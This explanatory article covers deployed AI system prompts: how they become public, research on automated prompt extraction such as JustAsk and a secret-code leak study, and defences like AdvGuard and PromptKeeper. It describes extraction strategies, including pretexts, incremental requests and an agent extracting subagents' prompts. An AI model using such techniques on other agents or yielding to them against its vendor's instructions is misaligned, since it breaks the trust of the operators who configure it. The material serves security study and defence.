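# System prompts of deployed AI models: who gains when they become public, and what they reveal

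## What is a system prompt, and how does it become public?

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its AI model. When someone asks ChatGPT, Claude or Grok a question, the model first receives thousands of words from the company, covering things like the product's name, today's date, which subjects need care, how long answers should be, and which tools are available. Users normally don't see this text. in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on the Washington Post, gives a range of 2,300 to 27,000 words for the prompts that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist, has gotten popular chatbots to disclose.

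Companies like system prompts because an edit takes effect almost at once, while retraining a model is slow and expensive. Some vendors, the companies that ship the products and write the prompts, publish part of what they write, and outsiders recover much of the rest. Once a prompt is public, people who want to break the product can read it as easily as people who want to check it, and most of the dispute over system prompts is about which group gains more.

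### One stream of text

A language model takes a single input, a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words, each turned into a number), and computes which token is likely to come next. Before each reply, the vendor's software builds this sequence from the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far and then any tool results, such as a web page or the contents of a file. Special markers show where one party's text stops and another's starts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model processes the vendor's rules with the same arithmetic as a user's message or a stranger's web page. It has no built-in partition between commands and data like the one in a well-written database program.

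The model gives the vendor's instructions more weight only because it is trained to. Vendors train their models on example conversations in which instructions conflict, and reward the reply that follows the higher-ranking one. The vendor usually ranks first, then a business customer that has built a product on the model, then the user. Text from a tool ranks last, and the model should treat it as information and ignore any orders in it. OpenAI calls its version of this ranking the instruction hierarchy. According to in.gr, Anna Neumann, a researcher at a German centre for trustworthy data science, told the Washington Post that system instructions take priority over the user's. That is what vendors aim for, but training produces only a strong tendency, and no code guarantees that it will hold in any given conversation.

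In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of its Claude models, Anthropic explains that it sometimes appends reminders to a user's message. It also warns the model that users can add their own text inside tags that claim to come from Anthropic. Because genuine and forged reminders appear in the same place, the model must use judgement to tell them apart.

Prompt extraction means getting a model to disclose its system prompt through conversation, which is possible because the prompt is text in the model's input like any other. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that it follows them instead of its user's or vendor's. The victim is often a user who asked for a summary of the page. A jailbreak is an input, usually from the user, that gets a model to do what its training or instructions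 forbid. Press reports tend to call all three "prompt injection".

### What the model receives, and what stays outside

A simple chatbot's system prompt may be a single document. In large products, the vendor's software assembles the prompt from several layers for each session.

Most people think of the system prompt as the core behaviour text. For Opus 5, this layer covers Anthropic's product list, refusals, medical and legal questions, tone, users in distress and political even-handedness. Another layer defines the tools, giving each tool's name, what it does, when to use it and the parameters it takes. In April 2026 Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed system prompts closely since at least 2024, obtained a list of 23 tools from the Claude chat product, including web search, weather, maps, recipe display and a search through the user's past chats (*Changes in the system prompt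 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). Anthropic's published text leaves out the descriptions of these tools, which Willison thinks are arguably more important than the published text for anyone who wants to make full use of the product.

Feature blocks are passages that the software adds to the prompt when a function is switched on, such as memory, file creation, or web search with its rules on citation. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, came across them in September 2026 when he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations. The published prompt no longer mentioned the tool, but the model still described rules for it and attributed them to a block that follows the core prompt. A model's account of its own input is weaker evidence than a vendor's file, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic has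 written about unpublished versions.

Coding agents have even more layers. A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands on the user's machine, and it can hand part of a task to a subagent, a helper model with its own system prompt. In *cchistory*, Zechner (2025) examined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that the main model had instructions to pass long, open-ended searches to a separate tool. The program also called a smaller model, with short, dedicated prompts, to title conversations, write the messages users see while they wait, and judge whether one command concealed another.

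Some of the vendor's text can also come later in the sequence. In April 2026, OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex, gained a feature that keeps it working until it judges that it has met a goal or has used up its budget. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* traces the feature mainly to two prompts that the program inserts at the end of a turn. The running prompt is the full text that the model receives in use, from every layer and every point in the sequence. The published prompt is the version that the vendor has released, and a recovered prompt is text that outsiders obtained and believe to be all or part of the running prompt.

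Other controls are missing from the prompt or only mentioned in it. The largest is training. In its evaluation of Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt further strengthened the model's handling of harmful requests. It compared this with the same model running without a system prompt through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to call it. Even then, the model refused many harmful requests.

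Classifiers are separate models that scan a conversation and trigger some action when they find a problem. The Opus 5 prompt lists six reminders that Anthropic may send when a classifier fires or another condition is met. It also describes a mechanism that routes some questions from the more capable Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which Anthropic says happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Permission checks are written in ordinary code, which won't run a command until the user approves it, whatever the model writes. Some checks also rely on a prompt. Zechner found that in Claude Code, the small model that looks for concealed commands works from a prompt, and the program uses its verdict to decide whether to stop and ask the user. Engineers call the prompts, tools and code around a model its scaffold. Someone who has the complete running prompt still lacks the rest of the scaffold and the model's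 training.

### Four routes to the public

Prompts become public when the vendor publishes them, when users find them by inspecting software on their own machines, when users extract them in conversation, or when the vendor releases them by accident.

Anthropic has been publishing its system prompts the longest. It shared the Claude 3 prompt once, in March 2024, according to the July edition of *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a vendor-by-vendor survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Regular publication began on 26 August 2024. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* quotes the announcement by Anthropic's Alex Albert, who promised a log of changes to the default prompts on claude.ai and the mobile apps and added that these prompts do not affect the API. Willison's *Anthropic Release Notes*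 (2024) notes that the first batch covered three models and was dated 12 July 2024, which is why the archive begins in July. The archive now has a page for each model, with dated entries. Willison turns these pages into a version history so anyone can compare two releases line by line.

Anthropic states some of the archive's limits on its index page, *System prompts*. The company says that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used when web search is on. The archive also omits the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

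xAI, Elon Musk's company, started to publish after a failure. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the prompt of its Grok bot on the social network X without authorisation, and Grok began to raise "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things. xAI apologised and put its prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* presented this as a first for a frontier AI company, but Anthropic had been doing it for nearly nine months.

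Some vendors publish prompts as a by-product of publishing code. OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Mistral's Vibe and Kimi CLI are open-source command-line agents, so anyone can read their source code, including the prompts. Willison found Vibe's prompts neatly organized in separate text files. Codex's public instructions for one model include a rule against mentioning goblins, raccoons and pigeons when they aren't relevant to the question.

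Claude Code is closed source, but it runs on the user's machine, where the user can examine it. Zechner recorded what the program sent to Anthropic's servers and found that the prompts and tool definitions shipped inside the program. He didn't have to persuade a model to reveal them, but he did have to run each version, because the program fills in parts of the text as it runs. Older versions were still available for download, so he could reconstruct how the prompt had changed from version 1.0.0 to 1.0.67. He also set up a site that checks for a new release every half hour.

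Inspection is often called a leak. In October 2026, ITHome's *OpenAI GPT-6 Sol 被破解，30 万字系统提示词已泄露*, a Chinese technology report, presented a recovered Codex prompt of 294,000 characters as an exposed core industry secret. Commenters quoted in the report were unimpressed. One thought the finder had simply taken the text from local files, and added that traces of it were visible in OpenAI's public Codex repository. If the commenters are right, the finder had inspected a text that was already partly public.

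Extraction through conversation is the oldest way system prompts have become public. In February 2023, users of Bing Chat, Microsoft's new search chatbot, got it to disclose its instructions, including one to keep its internal alias, "Sydney", secret. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a May 2025 report in The Verge, calls this a prompt injection attack, but in the terms used here it was prompt extraction, because the users themselves were trying to get the prompt. Extraction can also be routine. When OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several ways and got the same text each time. He concluded that the text was probably the real prompt and that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to be trying to prevent extraction.

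Prompts can also become public by accident, without any effort from outsiders. If a vendor includes code it meant to keep private in a public download, any prompts in that code are released too. For example, the source code of Claude Code leaked in 2026.

### Who publishes now

The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited both Anthropic and xAI with publishing system prompts. It listed xAI's prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as the text that xAI places before its API customers' own instructions. For OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google DeepMind's Gemini, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it reported no transparency on system prompts for frontier systems. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products, which,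 taken literally, overlooks xAI.

Willison is right on one reading. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic material, xAI blamed a line in Grok's prompt, but Willison found that line nowhere in the history of the public repository. xAI was copying prompts there by hand, and evidently did not copy all of them. By 2026 he may have stopped counting the repository as publication, though he gives no reason. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of code projects, suggests that the repository was still up about a year after xAI created it, but does not show that xAI keeps it current. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, praises Anthropic for publishing its system prompts and records no progress of any kind at xAI.

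On this evidence, Anthropic is the only vendor that clearly still publishes its chat prompts regularly, and it publishes only the core text. xAI has a public repository, but the direct evidence that xAI maintains it ends in November 2025. No other large vendor appears to publish its chat product's prompt.

A company that publishes system prompts may not do so for every product. Anthropic releases the prompt for its chat product but withholds the one for its coding agent, and OpenAI does the reverse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, commits the company to "further transparency" when it adapts behaviour in significant ways, and gives system messages as an example. Withholding ChatGPT's prompt doesn't obviously meet that commitment. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai have released trained models for anyone to run. Whoever hosts such a model writes its system prompt,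 and the three companies don't disclose the prompts for their own hosted services.

Regulators may get more information about system prompts than the public does. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in the report they send to the EU's AI Office on each model.

### Who can see what

The information asymmetry, then, is the difference between what the vendor knows about the running prompt and what everyone else can find out.

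| Party | Can see | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The whole running prompt, its past versions, the controls outside it, records of use | Which recovered texts outsiders hold in private |
| Attacker | Published prompts, open-source code, whatever inspection and extraction bring out | Training data, classifiers and code on the vendor's servers |
| Outside researcher | The same texts as the attacker | The same things, and whether a recovered text is complete |
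| Business customer | The system prompt it writes itself, and the vendor's documentation | Text that the vendor adds above its own |
| Ordinary user | The answers, their own settings, and a published prompt if they go looking | Most tool definitions and feature blocks |

Attackers and researchers have almost the same view of a system prompt, but an attacker can work from a fragment, since a successful attack is all the confirmation they need. A researcher who wants to say publicly what a vendor has told its model to do needs the text to be genuine and preferably complete.

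Even business customers may not see all the instructions a model receives. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, and it answered correctly although he had not supplied the date. When he added a system prompt asking for French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI was evidently inserting text above the customer's. Another user extracted what seems to be that text, including a default setting for how wordy answers should be. Willison suspected it was accurate but could not confirm it. A company that builds a product on the model is therefore testing its own instructions in combination with others it has never read. xAI, by contrast, had put its equivalent text in the public repository.

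Terms of service could widen the gap. Open licences, such as xAI's and the Apache licence on Vibe, permit inspection and reuse. For closed products, the relevant rule would be the clause against reverse engineering that commercial software commonly carries. That clause fits Zechner's work on Claude Code quite well, because he altered the program to examine it. It fits a plain question typed into a chat window poorly, because the user has taken nothing apart and the vendor's own product supplies the text. Some vendors' staff have also been relaxed about users seeing the prompts. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote, in a post he later deleted, that the company deliberately did not protect its prompts, because users should be able to see what it asks of Grok.

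A deleted post does not grant permission, however, and a researcher who publishes under her own name has to think about her account, her employer and perhaps legal trouble. An attacker has none of these worries and can open another account. So if a vendor's terms do forbid extraction, they mostly deter people who would have reported what they found.

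## Can a vendor keep a system prompt secret?

A vendor can make its system prompt harder to extract, perhaps much harder on the newest models, but it can't count on keeping the text secret. One reason is that the model has to read the prompt every time it answers, so the vendor can't keep only a scrambled copy, as a website can with passwords it only has to check.

A model can reword any prompt it can read, so a rule against repeating the exact words still leaves room for a summary with the same content. Vendors also want their models to answer questions about the product, such as whether it can search the web, and an accurate answer discloses a little of the prompt. Training rewards models for being helpful, and it doesn't sharply distinguish explaining what the product does from reciting its instructions. Even a model that never mentioned its prompt would reveal some of it, because anyone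 can raise a subject and see whether the model refuses.

People extract prompts by asking outright, by offering a pretext, by setting a task that involves the text, or by asking for a little at a time. They can also keep trying. If each attempt has a one in twenty chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One success is enough to make the prompt public, because whoever gets the text can post it.

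### An agent that keeps asking

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the process of asking a model for its system prompt. Their system, JustAsk, is a coding agent with a fixed list of 28 approaches, half of them single messages and half plans for a longer conversation. The agent sees only the target model's replies. After each attempt, it scores every approach as r + √2 · √(ln N / n), where r is the approach's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. It then tries the approach with the highest score. The second term is large for approaches the agent has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on one that succeeded by chance.

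The agent had 20 attempts at each of 41 models, which it reached through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Zheng and colleagues claim it succeeded on all 41. Success took an average of 4.8 turns for closed models, 2.4 for open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) and 1.3 for fine-tunes (versions that other developers have retrained). A single request worked on 33 of the models. The other eight, chiefly OpenAI's GPT models, required a planned conversation.

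The agent counted an extraction as a success when repeated attempts produced similar texts, whether or not they matched a real prompt. The 100% figure therefore shows that every model would describe its instructions fairly consistently, not that every prompt leaked. A model reached through an aggregator may also run without its vendor's chat prompt. By the researchers' own grading, only Grok disclosed its prompt word for word. In 68% of cases, the recovered text amounted to the model's basic identity and some generic principles about being helpful and avoiding harm.

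Tests on five working products are more informative, because these certainly have system prompts. The prompts JustAsk recovered had an average semantic similarity of 0.703 to the reference prompts, where 1 means that the scoring model rates two texts as having the same meaning. Scores ranged from 0.621 for the coding assistant Cursor to 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers could check the recovered text for Gemini CLI and Codex against public source code. It is less clear what they used as the true prompt for Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot, so the average should be treated with some caution. Three older extraction tools, which don't adapt to their target, averaged between 0.420 and 0.606 on the same products.

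Much of the success came from simply asking for the prompt. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, using a prompt the researchers had written down beforehand, an agent that just asked for the text scored about 0.80. The full system scored 0.889 after ten attempts, but with only three it did worse than the agent that just asked.

The project began when the researchers simply asked Claude Code for its system prompt and got it. Its subagents refused at first, but they disclosed theirs after the researchers told the main agent to use an extraction strategy on them. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens. A vendor that builds a product from several models therefore has to consider that one of them may extract the others' prompts.

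### Telling the model to keep quiet

The simplest defence is to add an instruction to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave four frontier models prompts whose text they knew, then ran their extraction with no defence, with a one-sentence rule against sharing the configuration, and with a passage of about 2,500 characters that described known kinds of attack and told the model to refuse when it recognised one. The scores measure how close the extracted text is in meaning to the true prompt, so lower is better for the vendor.

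| Model | No defence | "Do not reveal" rule | Description of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The short rule did very little, and Claude's score was slightly higher with it. The long passage helped every model, but an average of 0.587 is hard to interpret on its own.

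The 58.7% score measures how similar two texts are in overall meaning, not how much of the prompt leaked. Two texts on the same subject tend to score well above zero even if neither writer has seen the other's. The test prompts were largely generic. Judging by the template, each gave the model's name and developer, told it to be helpful, safe and honest, and listed common things to refuse, such as violence and malware, so a model with no prompt could have described itself in much the same terms.

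The experiment gives no score for such a guess, and the interpretation depends on that score. If a guess would score 0.5, the long passage removed more than half of the real leak (from 0.219 above the guess to 0.087 above it). If a guess would score 0.2, about three quarters of the leak remained. The score of 0.587 is well short of full disclosure, which would score close to 1, but nobody could call it secrecy without knowing how well a guess would score.

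Zheng and colleagues call the 18.4% reduction the practical upper bound for defences written into the prompt, but testing one passage on four models can't establish an upper bound, since a better passage might exist. They also don't report how often the long passage led models to refuse innocent questions about themselves, which is the drawback a vendor would most want to know about.

### A code that should never come out

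Planting a secret code in the system prompt avoids the trouble with similarity scores, because the model either prints the code or doesn't. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) ran this test, known in security as capture the flag, on every suitable text model in OpenRouter's catalogue as of 6 October 2026. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a human researcher steering it, then tried to get the code out, and only an exact copy counted as a leak.

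The agent captured the code from 296 of 363 models. Excluding 17 models that were unusable for the test, its success rate was 86%. Most captures came early, with 234 from ready-made techniques, nearly all of which needed just one message. The agent captured the code from another 59 models while working alone for about five and a half hours.

Then the captures almost stopped. By the team's tally, the last phase produced one in roughly 2,700 conversations. The 50 models that did not reveal the code include some of the newest flagships, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, while the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 both revealed it. This suggests that the leading labs have become better at training models to rank the vendor's instructions above the user's, although the pattern has exceptions, since GPT-5 did not reveal the code but the later GPT-5.2 did.

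Serpa and colleagues caution that a failed attack is limited evidence, because their campaign used one attacking model and another attacker might do better. The *Just Ask* researchers, for example, originally planted API keys and similar secrets in their test prompts, but dropped the idea because the secrets proved impractical to extract. Yet the Nevan agent extracted its code from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the four models in the *Just Ask* experiment. The agent may have had better techniques, or models may be less likely to reveal something labelled as a key than a meaningless string, though the Nevan team did not test this second explanation. A vendor that spent an afternoon trying and failing to extract its own secret would therefore have little reason to assume the secret was safe.

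The test also counted only full, verbatim leaks of the code, so a model could have withheld the code and still disclosed everything else in its prompt.

### Custom GPTs

The highest extraction rates come from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions and offer in OpenAI's store. According to Serpa and colleagues, *A large-scale empirical analysis of custom GPTs vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin et al., 2025) examined 14,904 custom GPTs and found 92.2% of them vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

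*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) reports the same number, but for how often instructions planted in outside content got a GPT to misuse its tools. In its extraction tests, 80.2% of top-ranked GPTs disclosed their prompt in response to one basic request. Wu and colleagues then tried twelve stronger methods on the GPTs that had refused, and the best method worked on 84.2% of them. Together, the basic request and that method would extract the prompts of about 97% of the sample. Every attempt to get details of custom tools and the contents of uploaded files also succeeded, across 40 tools and 24 files.

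Wu and colleagues partly blame OpenAI's own setup assistant. It writes instructions in a uniform format, which makes them easier to ask for, and it adds no protection. The extraction rates therefore describe mostly undefended prompts, written by people who may never have thought about extraction. They are a poor guide to how well a large vendor could protect its prompt if it tried.

### Defences outside the prompt

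A vendor that wants more protection than an instruction to keep the prompt secret can put software around the model or change the form in which the model receives its instructions.

An output filter compares the model's reply with the stored prompt and, if the two overlap too much, removes the passage or blocks the whole reply. This stops the model from reciting its instructions, but a paraphrase can pass because it shares few words with the original. The filter also has to hold text back until it has checked it, which is awkward in products that show the answer as the model writes it. And it can block information that the prompt includes for users, such as a shop's opening hours.

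PromptKeeper, a more elaborate defence of this kind, runs a statistical test on the probability the model assigned to its own reply. If the test suggests a leak, PromptKeeper discards the reply and has the model write another using a dummy prompt instead of the real one. The vendor needs access to the model's probabilities and pays for the second answer. If the test flags a reply by mistake, the user gets an answer written without the vendor's instructions.

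Detection of suspicious queries works earlier, before the model sees the message. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, published a detector called AdvGuard in October 2026. It proceeds as follows:

1. A small language model gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1, and AdvGuard blocks the message if the score is above 0.8.
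2. If the message passes, AdvGuard turns it into a vector and links it to the most similar earlier message in the session, provided the two are similar enough. Ordinary users change the subject, so their messages mostly stay unlinked. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request builds up a growing cluster.
3. Once a cluster has 30 messages, AdvGuard adds up the strength of its links and runs a statistical test for outliers.
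4. A neural network examines the shape of any outlying cluster, to separate extraction from innocent repetition such as editing an essay line by line. If it decides that the cluster is an attack, AdvGuard refuses the rest of the session.

In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary traffic, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary ones. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per message, which users wouldn't notice. However, it handled only about 22 messages a second, compared with 35 to 39 for two simpler detectors.

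The detector's errors could be a bigger problem than the delay. In the tests, one message in ten was an attack, and the share in real traffic would be far smaller. If one message in a thousand were an extraction attempt, and the detector caught 95% of attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages, then out of 100,000 messages it would stop 95 attempts and about 1,000 innocent messages.

Extraction can also take far fewer messages than the 30-message minimum, and JustAsk needed only 2.8 turns on average. An attack that short never reaches the clustering steps, so the vendor depends on the first step. When Nayan and colleagues tested that step alone on conversational traffic, it caught 69% of attack messages. It caught 95% or more in a different test with other attack collections. All their test messages were in English, while more than half of the Nevan captures involved another language.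 An attacker can also spread the attempts over several accounts, a case that Nayan and colleagues exclude from their claims.

A vendor can also replace the real prompt with a substitute. A language model first turns each token into a vector, so a vendor that controls the model can supply vectors directly instead of text. With ProxyPrompt, the vendor starts from the real prompt and a set of representative user queries, and an optimisation procedure makes repeated small adjustments to a set of vectors so that they do the same job as the prompt. If someone then gets the model to repeat its instructions, it has only the substitute to work from, which doesn't contain the original wording.

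Zheng and colleagues point out that ProxyPrompt requires the model's weights and a way to feed it vectors, and a company that rents a model through an API has neither. The vendor would presumably also have to repeat the optimisation after each edit, losing much of the speed that makes system prompts attractive. ProxyPrompt's substitute hides the prompt's wording better than its rules, because a model that still follows the rules shows them in its behaviour.

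SysVec, another research system, encodes the instructions deeper in the model, as vectors like the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next when the model processes text. The input then contains no prompt text for the model to repeat. According to Nayan and colleagues, this too requires access to the model. Nobody can proofread a vector, so a mistaken instruction would be hard to find. It's also doubtful that a vector could fully replace a long deployed prompt, since the model needs exact details such as tool names and today's date.

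Nayan and colleagues compared several of these defences under an automated attack called LeakAgent. The results below are for Qwen 2.5, an open model that the attack almost always succeeded against when there was no defence. Prompt obfuscation is related to ProxyPrompt and searches for an alternative version of the prompt.

| Defence | Prompts recovered exactly | Semantic similarity | What the vendor needs |
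|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.99 | Nothing |
| Reminders before and after the user's message | 93% | 0.99 | Control of the input text |
| Output filter | 19% | 0.63 | The prompt and every reply |
| Prompt obfuscation | 4% | 0.30 | A new optimisation for each prompt |
| PromptKeeper | 0% | 0.21 | Reply probabilities, control of generation |
| AdvGuard | 1% | 0.25 | The user's messages, in order |

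Reminders failed here much as the "do not reveal" rule had failed on the frontier models. The output filter stopped most exact copies but let much of the meaning through. The other three defences did far better, with no clear winner among them. AdvGuard's own developers produced these results, using four open models, including GPT-2, which dates from 2019. It is unknown whether the defences would do as well on a current flagship model with a prompt of many thousands of words.

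All of these defenses guard only against leaks through conversation, so they don't protect a prompt that users can find on their own machines, such as Claude Code's.

### What to leave out of the prompt

Standard security advice assumes that prompts leak. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes widely used lists of software risks, and its 2025 list for language model applications includes system prompt leakage. As quoted by Serpa and colleagues, OWASP advises vendors not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords, API keys and database connection details should be stored where the model can't read them. The software around the model can hold the key and use it when the model requests a search, so the model never needs to see the key.

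Access control also belongs outside the prompt, because users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Suppose a company tells its internal assistant that only managers may see salaries, but gives the assistant access to the whole payroll. An employee who persuades the model to ignore the rule gets the salaries, even if the prompt never leaks. If the payroll database instead checks who is asking and returns only the records that person may see, the model never receives the other salaries and can't reveal them. Serpa and colleagues likewise recommend that, for any behaviour that matters, ordinary code should check the model's output and approve consequential actions. A shop can then state its $50 refund limit in the prompt, because the payment system will reject a $500 refund regardless of who has read the rule.

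## How can outsiders check that a recovered prompt is genuine and complete?

A recovered prompt comes without proof of where it came from. It is usually a long text file on GitHub with a model's name at the top. Anyone drawing conclusions from it has to ask whether it is real, complete and current. A file could reproduce the vendor's rules on medical advice word for word but leave out every tool definition and date from a version the vendor replaced months ago.

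Either the person who posts a recovered prompt or the model itself can introduce false text. A link to the conversation on the vendor's own site largely rules out fabrication by the person. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, he linked to the chat, so readers could see that the model had written the words he quoted. The link doesn't show that the model was right, because language models write plausible text whether or not they have anything to base it on. Even a model with no system prompt can produce a convincing one on request.

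### Agreement between attempts

One check is to extract the prompt several times and see whether the results agree. Zheng and colleagues measure this agreement with a consistency score, the mean of the semantic similarity between texts recovered with the same method and the similarity between texts recovered with different methods. They count a score of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction. GPT-5.2 Codex, for instance, scored 0.846 with the same method and 0.809 across methods, for a consistency score of 0.828.

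A model can pass this test by inventing a prompt and repeating it. Suppose a company offers a model with no system prompt, and a researcher asks it three times for its instructions. Each time it writes that it is a helpful assistant, should be honest, and must refuse to help with violence. The three pairs of texts have similarities of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.87, an average of 0.90. Other methods produce the same ideas in a different format, and agreement across methods is 0.76. The consistency score is (0.90 + 0.76) / 2 = 0.83, well above the threshold, although there was no prompt to recover. The model's training leads it to describe itself in much the same way each time.

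Taking the mean also makes the test easier to pass. If a model's outputs agree at 0.95 when the researcher repeats one method, they need to agree at only 0.45 across methods for the mean to reach 0.7.

Zheng and colleagues report that the consistency score tracks accuracy closely. In conversations where they knew the true prompt, the score had a correlation of 0.94 with the recovered text's similarity to that prompt. But every model in that comparison had a prompt, so the result doesn't show how the score behaves when there isn't one. The score and the similarity might also rise together simply because the model has disclosed more by the end of a long conversation than at the start. The researchers accept in the paper's limitations that where no public text exists, the score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy".

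Claude Opus 4.5 had a consistency score of 0.874 in the main experiment, but that doesn't mean the extracted text was 87% correct. In the defence experiment, text extracted from the same model had a similarity of only 0.600 to the true prompt, even with no defence in place. The two figures come from different prompts, so they don't contradict each other.

Recovered copies of a prompt that match word for word are much stronger evidence that it is genuine than copies that match only in meaning. If a model is inventing a 200-word passage and has a 95% chance of choosing the same word as last time at each step, the chance that it reproduces the whole passage is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. When separate conversations and different methods keep producing the same long text, the model is almost certainly copying something. However, it could be copying from its training data, which may include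 old leaks. The product may also run with settings that always select the most likely next word, which would make an invented passage repeat exactly too. Wording the request in several different ways helps rule out this kind of repetition.

Of the 41 JustAsk recoveries, only Grok's was word for word. Another 12 were detailed descriptions with specific rules. The remaining 28 (68%) were generic descriptions, which are the easiest texts for a model to produce consistently without a system prompt.

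### Was there a prompt to recover?

OpenRouter passes requests to the interfaces that vendors and hosting companies offer to developers, and those interfaces often leave out the vendor's chat prompt. Anthropic doesn't apply its claude.ai prompt to the API, so the text JustAsk recovered from Opus 4.5 in the main experiment was probably not that prompt. It may have been the model's description of habits it learned in training, which is worth studying but isn't a system prompt.

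OpenAI and xAI appear to add their own text to API customers' prompts. But 23 of the 41 models were open-weight and another six were fine-tunes, so the host decided what prompt to use, if any. Some of these models have a short default prompt in the template that formats their input, while others may have none. Without knowing which models had a prompt, nobody can say what share of the 41 recovered texts were real prompts.

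The models' answers about who made them add to the doubt. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong developer, five of them naming OpenAI, yet all eleven passed the consistency test. When Zheng and colleagues tried other methods on the eleven, six never named the right company, two gave mixed answers, and three gave the right answer after the researchers told them which interface they were using. The researchers attributed the errors to training data that contained output from other companies' models. But a vendor's chat prompt normally gives the model's name and maker near the beginning, as the one for Fable 5 does, so a model with such a prompt should have had the right answer available.

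A researcher may also recover all or part of a real prompt that belongs to another product. *Your system prompt was never a secret* (System Prompt Open, 2026), the JustAsk team's online gallery, reports that Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model, sometimes began its answer with the known opening of GPT-4's system prompt before correcting itself. Some fine-tuned models mixed fragments of the base model's prompt with their own instructions.

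### Comparison with known texts

The best check is to compare the recovered text with a copy obtained some other way. Zheng and colleagues could do this for four products.

| Product | Source of the known text | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, file-search subagent | Prompt that Piebald AI took from the downloadable program | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Prompt that xAI put on GitHub | 0.89 |
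| Gemini CLI | Public source code | 0.872 |
| Codex | Public source code | 0.671 |

The Claude Code comparison is the most persuasive. The recovered prompt and the one from the program both restrict the subagent to reading files and list the same kinds of forbidden change. For Grok, JustAsk recovered the tag that encloses the safety policy, the principle of "maximal truthfulness" and details of the SuperGrok subscription. But Grok's prompts had been public for months before this test, so the model might have been trained on earlier versions, and it is hard to tell whether a model is repeating its current prompt or text from its training data.

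JustAsk did much worse at recovering the system prompt of Codex than that of Gemini CLI, although both are open-source command-line tools. With a closed product, an outsider wouldn't know whether the recovered prompt was as good as the one from Gemini CLI or as poor as the one from Codex.

Zheng and colleagues also cite as validation the fact that 91% of the recovered prompts contained explicit statements of priority, in line with published work on how models should rank instructions. This is weak support, because a model that learned such a ranking in training can describe it even if its system prompt doesn't contain it. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's findings that priority rules appeared mainly in frontier models and that most recoveries were generic.

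Similarity scores can mislead. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered versions of an instruction to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. The first keeps nearly every word but tells the agent to refuse each step, while the second keeps the meaning but rewrites it in a tagged format. On ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, the first scored 84 out of 100 and the second scored 27. The first version's score was also higher on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual words in context, by 97 to 87. JustAsk uses a different measure that compares whole texts, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But a system prompt consists largely of rules about what to do and what not to do, so a missing "not" matters more than many wording changes that preserve the meaning.

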